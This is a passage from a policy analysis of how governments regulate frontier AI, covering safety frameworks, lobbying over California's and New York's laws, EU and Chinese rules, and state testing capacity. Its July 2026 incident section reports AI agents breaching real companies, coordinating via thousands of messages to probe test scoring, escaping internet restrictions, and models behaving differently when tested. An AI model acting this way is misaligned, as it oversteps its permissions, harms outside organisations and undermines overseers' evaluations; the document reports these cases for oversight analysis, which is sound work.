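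The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety case assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure.

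Boeing did know its aircraft best, as the argument assumes, but that knowledge stayed inside the company, even though the FAA had legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. The same problem could arise in AI if evaluators learn mainly what developers choose to pass on.

But one disaster can't show how often delegation fails. For most of the preceding decade, US airlines had almost no passenger deaths while flying aircraft approved under much the same system. The FAA also had detailed design standards and decades of accident data. When the standards failed, it could ground the aircraft, as it did with the 737 MAX for about 20 months. A government can't withdraw an AI model in this way once its weights are on thousands of computers.

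### Problems that testers found and developers fixed

Evidence from AI gives some direct support to the premise about state tests. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic reported the same month, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), that one weakness government testers found led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just patching them.

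In these cases the division of labour worked as its defenders describe. The developers had already tested their products and missed the flaws. The officials found the flaws because they had good access and specialist skills. They didn't need legal powers, since the companies wanted the flaws fixed.

The companies' willingness to fix these flaws also limits what we can conclude. A flaw belongs in the row of the table where the state has nothing to enforce if an engineer can repair it in a day and it could embarrass the company if found by a criminal. A finding that would cost the developer a month of sales would be a harder case, but neither side has published a clear account of a government tester producing one. These examples also come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed than one they left alone.

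### OpenAI's ratings and its shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 comes closer to a case of a developer acting at its own expense. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for cyber risk. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

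OpenAI was free to grade itself and still gave its top grade, even though that rating restricted what it could sell and invited more attention from governments. The rating didn't stop the release, which began two days later. That is consistent with OpenAI having found adequate safeguards, but also with the company relaxing a threshold once a model reaches it. AISI's published test of Astra doesn't settle the question, because AISI ran it without the classifiers that protect the public version.

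Later that month OpenAI went further and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the defenders' best example, because the company's own staff found the problem and no regulator had to order it to hold the model back. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

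Two things weaken the example. A customer has little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's. The company was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had attacked another company in July, a senator had opened an investigation, and the White House had already asked it to limit an earlier model. Defenders can answer that such pressure is part of the design, since a pyramid of sanctions is supposed to make firms behave well before anyone uses it. That is a fair reply, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was due to OpenAI's framework and how much to the threat of harsher measures.

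### How graders rate the frameworks

If writing a plan makes a firm manage its risks, the plans should be good enough to guide that work, but independent gradings are discouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve frameworks a median score of 18 percent and found them weakest in the areas that matter most to this theory.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, although a developer's special knowledge should be most useful there. For significant decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks say the company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", and it is unclear who has the final say.

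The companies also lack much of the internal policing that Ayres and Braithwaite consider essential. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. According to the study, frameworks currently work better for helping a company learn than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

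Still, the Future of Life Institute's summer index found that developers' frameworks became more complete as legal deadlines approached. This strengthens the case for management-based regulation over voluntary commitments.

Defenders have several replies to the low scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* itself concedes that the scores may be natural in a young field, since the criteria come from industries that have had decades to learn. Companies score much higher on criteria written for AI. The graders also scored written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised, especially if its lawyers fear lawsuits over the text.

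The young-field defence is only partly convincing. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Appointing a risk executive and starting an internal audit do not depend on new science, and banks and airlines have done both for years. The defence is stronger for risk analysis, where even the combined best practices would score only 39 percent.

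### A developer that rewrote its pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

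The change exposes a gap in the argument for self-assessment, because a developer can loosen its framework before the state holds it to that framework. Anthropic had the highest score in the independent grading, so it was not a weak performer escaping an obligation that others were meeting. Other companies also judge their risks partly by what competitors do, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could weaken standards collectively over time. If each company relaxes its standards because another might, they can all end up with lower standards than any of them would have chosen alone.

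Anthropic's defenders can say that a company that stops alone may lose influence without making the world safer, because a less careful rival takes the lead. They can add that a plan nobody may revise differs from a fixed rule only in who wrote it. Plans are preferable because they can be revised, and Anthropic revised its plan in public. It also showed some restraint afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

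These replies show that the change may have been reasonable, but not that Anthropic should have been the one to decide. Under the scheme that Ayres and Braithwaite propose, Anthropic would have taken the new text to an agency, which could have accepted or refused the argument about competitors. An agency could also find out whether all the leading developers would accept the same limit, which no single company can arrange. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the more modest point that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. California and the EU now require companies to explain important changes, which helps readers but doesn't let anyone veto the changes.

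### The incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack a real company, and METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

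On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including one it used only internally, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest test took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot.

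These events bear on the claim that developers know their models best. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For at least four days, Hugging Face knew more about the attack than the developer whose models had carried it out. A developer can evidently know how a model was built without knowing what hundreds of copies of it are doing at a given time.

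The incidents also cast doubt on the premise about state tests. Most such tests are run shortly before a release to find out what customers or criminals might do with the model. In July the harm came from testing itself, and no customer was involved. A government evaluator who receives a model a few weeks before launch may miss the riskiest period, and must also contain the model during its own cyber tests. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so even a well-timed evaluation may give misleading results.

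Defenders have a good answer on timing. Pre-release tests assess the finished product, but a management-based rule applies to a developer's plans, which can cover everything it does before release, including how it isolates its experiments. California already requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. On this reading, the events of July revealed a gap in developers' plans that a regulator can require them to fill. A fixed rule about release would not have covered the problem.

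They can also point out that OpenAI then stopped valuable work without a legal order. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, saying it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India traced the September pause to the agent that had contacted the chatbot, while Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

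Still, the second pause followed a new failure, which happened after the first pause had ended. Learning from accidents made aviation and nuclear power safer, and it is a reasonable way to improve a plan when the accidents are small. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no second attempt. The July incidents were serious but did limited damage, so developers could learn from them in a way that a worse accident might not allow.

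### From a good reason to an explanation

Even if the design is sound, governments may have chosen it for other reasons. If officials had been following the theory, we would expect them to adopt its conditions as well as its central idea. Those conditions are someone with authority to judge the plans, reliable inspection, and sanctions large enough to change a company's calculations. The EU has gone furthest towards meeting them, and its drafters' attention to weak tests and evaluators who lack independence suggests that they had the standard failures in mind. Problem-solving plausibly explains much of what the EU adopted.

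The theory can explain why all these governments ask developers to write their own assessments, but it has more trouble explaining why several of them omitted outside checks. Coglianese and Lazer list outside auditors among the things that may be critical to making management-based rules work, although they warn that an auditor paid by the firm has a reason to be lenient. Lawmakers in California and New York dropped compulsory outside checks from their bills. China did impose official approval and fixed pass marks, but for political content, where the state is confident that it knows what it wants.

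## The view that industry influence produced the pattern

A simple explanation for the missing outside checks in California and New York is that lawmakers removed them because companies objected. An official document comes close to confirming this for California. The evidence from New York and Brussels is more mixed, and almost none from Washington ties a particular company to the change.

### Lobbying, templates and knowledge

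Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The best-known version of the idea is in the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because an established company may benefit if new competitors need an expensive licence.

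AI companies could influence the rules by at least three routes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on a text | A trade group asks lawmakers to delete an audit clause | The draft changes after the request, and the drafters explain why |
| Supplying the template | Lawmakers turn a company's existing practice into law | The company's version is older, the contents match, and the drafters acknowledge the source |
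| Controlling the knowledge | Officials can judge a model only by the company's own tests | Officials accept the company's criteria because they have no others |

Many accusations of regulatory capture show only that the industry liked the result. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a more demanding standard. A critic should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's preference, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift.

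A company may support a rule because it already complies, because the rule will burden its rivals, because it fears something harsher, or because it thinks the rule is right. Anthropic gave two of these reasons in its letter supporting California's S.B. 53. It argued that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety work. The second reason serves the public's interests and Anthropic's equally well, so the company's support doesn't show which mattered more to it.

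### California, from S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

In August 2024, before S.B. 1047 reached the governor, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a planned AI safety agency and the power to punish companies for breaking safety rules when no harm had occurred or was imminent. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, a news report, describes the changes as concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic had signalled in a July letter, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2024), that it could support an amended bill. Wiener confirmed the connection in a statement quoted in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), saying he believed he had met the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry".

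Many critics still wanted to stop the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, had told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that even the amended bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, every major AI company was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a group that was, though members don't always share their trade group's position.

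People outside the companies also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state assembly that it still had substantial problems after its amendments. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it too, but she is not a clear example of an independent critic. As Maginative noted, she was also running an AI company valued at about a billion dollars.

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Trade groups had made much the same argument. This overlap doesn't show that they persuaded him, although Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that he had given in to industry pressure. Newsom also insisted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he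 appointed a working group to advise on a new law.

Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, was milder from the start and lost more on the way.

| Clause | S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024 | S.B. 53, summer 2025 | S.B. 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audit | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Developer says whether it has it | No duty |
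| Who keeps the law's scope up to date | A state board | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Size test besides computation | $100 million training cost | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protection for contractors who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |

The best evidence of lobbying in this record is a September analysis of S.B. 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee lists the late changes to the bill and says that legislators made them "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the audit, lowered the penalty, narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, and kept developers' assessments of models used in-house out of public view. The opponents on record were mostly business and technology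 associations.

The removal of the audit requirement comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Newsom's own working group had emphasised independent evaluation, which is a reasonable guide to what the public interest required. A shortage of auditors doesn't easily explain the removal, because an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had already dealt with that problem by delaying the duty until 2030. The working group also did not simply speak for industry, even though Li, the critic of S.B. 1047, was one of its three leaders. However, the committee does not match each change to an opponent, so we don't know who asked for the audit to be removed.

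The opponents did not get everything they wanted. In their joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet asked legislators to stop exempting developers on the basis of revenue, to allow 60 days to correct violations, and to leave out special whistleblower rules for AI. The legislature refused all three requests. It had even raised the revenue threshold, which suited smaller developers but went against the three groups' argument that small companies can build dangerous models.

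Employees of AI companies also had some influence. Legislators expanded the whistleblower protections in S.B. 1047 shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter asking for them, according to The Markup (2024).

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than S.B. 53. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. To make sure the bill reached DeepSeek, its sponsors also covered models made by "distillation", in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one.

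That December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported this, citing two people who had seen the draft, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same. The release ban, the distillation clause and the higher fines were all dropped.

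The legislature won some concessions in the final deal, which restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, required more detail in safety frameworks and created the new office in the Department of Financial Services (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). The deal also set the maximum fine for repeat violations at $3 million, whereas Hochul had proposed a maximum of $1 million for any violation.

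The yearly audit and the whistleblower section also disappeared. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both changes to the governor's amendments. CSIS links the loss of the audit to industry opposition but does not name the companies involved.

One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had "scared" Governor Hochul. The committee, Leading the Future, had just released an advertisement against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. The advertisement appeared in the same week as the governor's draft, so it can hardly have prompted the draft, though the committee's earlier threats might have. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect her decisions. Her official reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate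 specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

Two details count against a simple account of industry capture. Tech:NYC, New York's technology lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources, and Hochul's draft did not reflect those preferences. Removing the distillation clause also benefited DeepSeek, but none of these accounts suggests that DeepSeek asked for the removal. Tech:NYC (2025) still praised the governor for aligning the law with California's, because a single standard gives companies clearer expectations. A desire for consistency could explain most of Hochul's changes, but it doesn't explain why the consistent standard had to be the weaker one.

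### Brussels, Washington and Utah

The EU's drafters kept a duty of external evaluation in the Code of Practice, although the AI Act does not require it. Companies complained, but Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the drafting group on technical safeguards, argued that they should not "grade their own homework". The final clause, which CSIS describes as somewhat reduced in scope, exempts similarly safe models and companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

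Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did, including separate workshops. The complaint is evidence that developers had this access, but not that it produced the exemptions. There was also a real shortage of evaluators, as California's committee had recognised. Companies seem to have secured a reduction in what this clause requires, but not to have prevailed in the main argument over it.

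In spring 2026, the White House came closer to compulsory review than at any time since Trump's return to office. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which future models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

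CSIS reports that the administration hesitated over this point but does not say that any company caused the hesitation. Trump's opposition to AI regulation since the start of his term may be enough to explain it. Ten days after he signed the order, his government put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers controlled its policy.

The documented opponent of Utah's H.B. 286 was the White House. The bill, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and in some cases a child protection plan, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill then died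 in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the letter with helping to stop it. The letter is evidence of federal pressure on a state. Companies may have encouraged that pressure, but the letter doesn't show that they did. In June, Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

### The companies' practice as the template

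If lawmakers start from what companies already do, they are unlikely to require much that companies would find difficult, so companies would have little to lobby against.

This route is documented for California, where a State Senate press release says that developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments, and that S.B. 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The companies seem to have helped write the commitments, since CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with them in the weeks before the summit. Their role matters most for Britain, where the Seoul commitments are still the main instrument.

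Anthropic's transparency proposal may also have served as a template. The company published it on 7 July 2025 and suggested exempting developers with revenues below roughly $100 million. Nine days later, California's committee proposed a $100 million revenue threshold, saying it wanted to spare small startups. The match may be a coincidence, since $100 million is a round number and the committee's summary of the amendments does not cite Anthropic.

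The legislature then adopted a structure similar to that of Anthropic's proposal and added to it. According to CSIS, the proposal has no security measures for model weights, which all the other frameworks CSIS compared include, and it requires less incident reporting than most of them.

Codifying existing practice lets companies comply quickly and makes it riskier for them to abandon that practice. But the state laws then have the same omissions as the companies' frameworks. Neither lets an outsider set the acceptable level of risk.

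### Knowledge that only the company has

Influence through knowledge is the hardest kind to detect, because it can work without anyone asking for anything. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office enforces the Act using criteria that developers partly define. The Code requires companies to justify many decisions, but lets them decide how much justification is enough and which other judgements are worth disclosing.

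Her best example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a dangerous task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable but unwilling, and disclosed this choice. A company that counted refusals as failures would report a less dangerous model, and an official comparing the two scores would need to notice that the companies had counted refusals differently. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements.

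The Astra example also shows that a company can control knowledge without abusing it, since OpenAI's choice made its own model look more dangerous. To prove capture by this route, we would need a case in which officials accepted a company's self-serving criterion that an independent expert would have rejected. There is no well-documented case yet, but officials who lacked the knowledge to reject such a criterion probably wouldn't notice that they had accepted one.

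Industry groups also supply economic evidence. CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

### Lobbying and campaign money

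In federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying, and Meta reported about $26 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they are a poor measure of lobbying on frontier AI, especially for Meta.

In New York, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation, according to Transformer. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, claimed in a press release that large technology firms spent "millions" against the bill (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). He had an interest in making the opposition look strong, and "Big Tech" lobbying totals may include spending on other bills.

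Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that the committee singled out Bores. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Bores had held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul.

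The sums are evidence of how much the companies cared, but poor evidence of what the companies obtained. A large fund can discourage politicians even if none of it is spent, and an expensive campaign may fail. Technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, yet in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA, a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

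### An industry that wanted different things

Developers disagreed openly about regulation, so "industry influence" did not reflect a single set of wishes. OpenAI favoured licences for powerful models in 2023. Anthropic supported S.B. 53, while the main trade associations opposed it or demanded changes. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter.

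The resulting laws are much closer to what Anthropic asked for than to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. A more precise version of the influence theory would therefore be that developers who already published safety frameworks won laws that cost them little to comply with and required their competitors to publish frameworks too. This fits Stigler's idea better than it fits the usual picture of an industry fighting off regulation.

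Even this version does not easily explain Illinois, which started from a similar text but kept the compulsory audit. Virginia and Connecticut have also passed laws based on independent verification. If companies could remove outside checks wherever they liked, these three states would probably not have them.

### Companies and standards in China

In China, industry is harder to separate from the state that regulates it. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes policymaking as a funnel. Real problems and Communist Party ideology set the direction. Scholars, AI scientists and corporate lobbyists then compete to offer ideas, and party and state agencies turn some of them into rules.

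China's 2023 rules on generative AI changed much as one would expect if industry had influenced them. The April draft made providers responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could promise. The final version in July only required them to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and it exempted models that the public can't use. Companies and scholars had criticised the draft, but the government also wanted a competitive AI industry, so it had its own reason to loosen the rules.

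Companies have a more regular role in drafting standards. Chinese national standards list the organisations that drafted them, which commonly include technology companies as well as universities and state institutes. Taking part in drafting AI standards gives developers a chance to influence details such as sample sizes and pass marks, and gives the state access to their expertise. Showing that companies had captured the process would require comparing successive drafts with their comments and finding that the tests became easier at their request.

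Companies have much less room to bargain over the categories of forbidden content. No company is likely to have asked for a test on "core socialist values", and a provider that fails can't open its service. Industry influence may therefore explain how strict some Chinese tests are, but it doesn't explain what they test for. The voluntary frontier frameworks, the part of Chinese policy that most resembles Western practice, came largely from a state-backed laboratory, a consultancy and, later, Z.AI. They seem more likely to have been borrowed from abroad than to have resulted from domestic lobbying.

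### Coevolution

CSIS offers a rival explanation, which it calls "coevolution". The American and European texts developed side by side between late 2023 and 2025, and many of the same people worked on both. Bengio campaigned for S.B. 1047 and began work on the EU's Code soon after the veto. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the report by Newsom's working group. Several civil society organisations took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some with funding from the same philanthropies. The overlap extends to CSIS's own report, whose co-author Laura Caroli has since become an adviser to a political group in the European Parliament.

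Governments also copied one another's numbers. The state laws still use the computing threshold from Biden's executive order. Utah's failed bill had California's computing threshold, $500 million revenue test and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. New York copied California more literally, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

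CSIS contrasts coevolution with the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's ability to spread its rules abroad. Companies may apply a European rule worldwide because separate products would cost more, and other governments may then adopt the rule too. CSIS doubts that this happened with frontier AI, mainly because Biden's order came before the AI Act was final. CSIS may slightly understate Europe's role, since the California committee's September analysis says that S.B. 53 was inspired by the AI Act as well as by S.B. 1047 and the working group. But the influence was limited, since California did not adopt the EU's lower computing threshold or its wider list of harms.

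An older theory from sociology explains why such borrowing is common. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law or from bodies on which an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure arises when an organisation doesn't know what works and so copies others. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and networks and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

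Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures each fit parts of the AI record. The White House's letter to Utah was close to coercion, although it blocked a rule instead of spreading one. Hochul's use of California's text looks like imitation, and Bengio's and Bommasani's work on several texts is a good example of normative pressure. DiMaggio and Powell also argued that organisations can become more alike without becoming more effective. Governments might likewise have agreed on frameworks and model reports because these had become the accepted way to regulate AI, before anyone knew whether they prevented harm.

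Coevolution doesn't rule out industry influence. CSIS includes the companies among the shared participants, and a small group of developers advised on nearly every text. After California enacted a version that companies could accept, that version became a benchmark for other states, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect". Lobbying in California may therefore have weakened New York's law without any company having to persuade Hochul. This explanation of New York's final text needs the fewest assumptions, because New York certainly copied California's law and the committee has said why California's version was weak.

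The two accounts differ more on what the experts contributed. Bengio's campaign for external evaluation failed in Sacramento but partly succeeded in Brussels, where he was helping to write the text. If companies had controlled the process, the campaign should have failed in both places.

### Why borrowed designs count for less

Agreement among governments is stronger evidence that the common pattern works if each government assessed it separately than if some copied others. This matters because defenders of the pattern sometimes cite the agreement as evidence. Suppose that a design is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a government studying it has a 70 percent chance of judging it correctly. If four governments study it separately and all approve, the probability that it is good rises to about 97 percent. If only one studies it and approves, and the other three copy that decision,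 the probability is 70 percent.

Governments fall somewhere between copying and judging independently, because a government that copies may also check what it is copying. But many of the apparently independent endorsements of the present design go back to a few sources, chiefly the companies' first frameworks, the Seoul commitments, Biden's compute threshold and the final text of S.B. 53. China developed its own binding system more independently, but for a different purpose, which was to regulate what chatbots may say in public.

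By the same reasoning, departures from a borrowed text are more informative than the text itself. New York knew of California's 15-day deadline and chose 72 hours instead. Illinois decided to require an audit of developers' assessments even though two larger states had dropped that requirement.

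## The view that governments lack the capacity to do more

Governments may also rely on developers' assessments because they can't produce their own. To assess a frontier model independently, a government would need people who can design and run the tests, a suitable version of the model, and the right to demand it. A government without these can ask the developer to report what it knows, then have its few experts check some of the answers. Tax authorities similarly let people file their own returns, then inspect a small share themselves.

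On this view, the four systems look alike because all four governments lack the same capacities. Officials didn't need lobbyists to persuade them to adopt the arrangement, and they may not even have thought it was a good one.

### Three kinds of capacity

State capacity here means the staff, technical access and legal authority to test frontier models. Staff need the right skills, money and computing power. Their technical access must let them see what a model can do, which usually requires a version with weakened safeguards and enough time to test it. Legal authority is the right to demand that access and act on the results.

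One kind of capacity is a poor substitute for another. Experts can't test a model that its developer withholds, and a right to demand models is of little use to an office without testers. More money mostly pays for staff, but access in the United States and Britain depends on the developer's consent, and only a legislature can change that permanently.

### Staff, money and pay

| Evaluator | All staff | Specialists | Money |
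|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | Probably fewer than 85 | Unknown | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| AI Office (EU) | 125 to 140 or more | More than 40 in the AI safety unit | €46.5 million in initial funding |
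| Cyberspace Administration and testing institutes (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest team. It had about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By the following spring it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the 2025 to 2026 accounts of its parent department, DSIT. The institute lists leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

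The American centre is much smaller than the British institute. An Associated Press report from November 2026, published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reaches about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan, and estimates that the institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. If the institute still had about 250 people, the centre had fewer than 85.

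Published figures for the staff of the EU's AI Office conflict. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission announced another 38 people at the end of July (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Yet an AFP article in The New Indian Express gave the total in October as around 125. That number may come from the Commission's web page *European AI Office*, which still gives the autumn 2025 figure of "more than 125". Virkkunen's figure is probably more reliable.

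Whichever total is right, most of the office does not work on frontier models. Some of its six units promote robotics, health research and innovation. Even if all 38 newcomers had joined the safety unit, it would have had only about 80 people, and the office also has to enforce other rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated images. The office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They can advise on which tests to run, but the office still needs people to run them.

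Neither the Chinese regulator nor the institutes that may test models for it appear to publish comparable figures.

Governments struggle to recruit specialists because AI companies pay far more. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. The American centre's entire annual allocation would cover ten salaries of $1 million, with nothing left for other expenses.

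Some experts accept lower pay to work for a government. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the American centre, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute. The British institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates. But a government can't expect to hire many experts if they have to give up most of their income to join.

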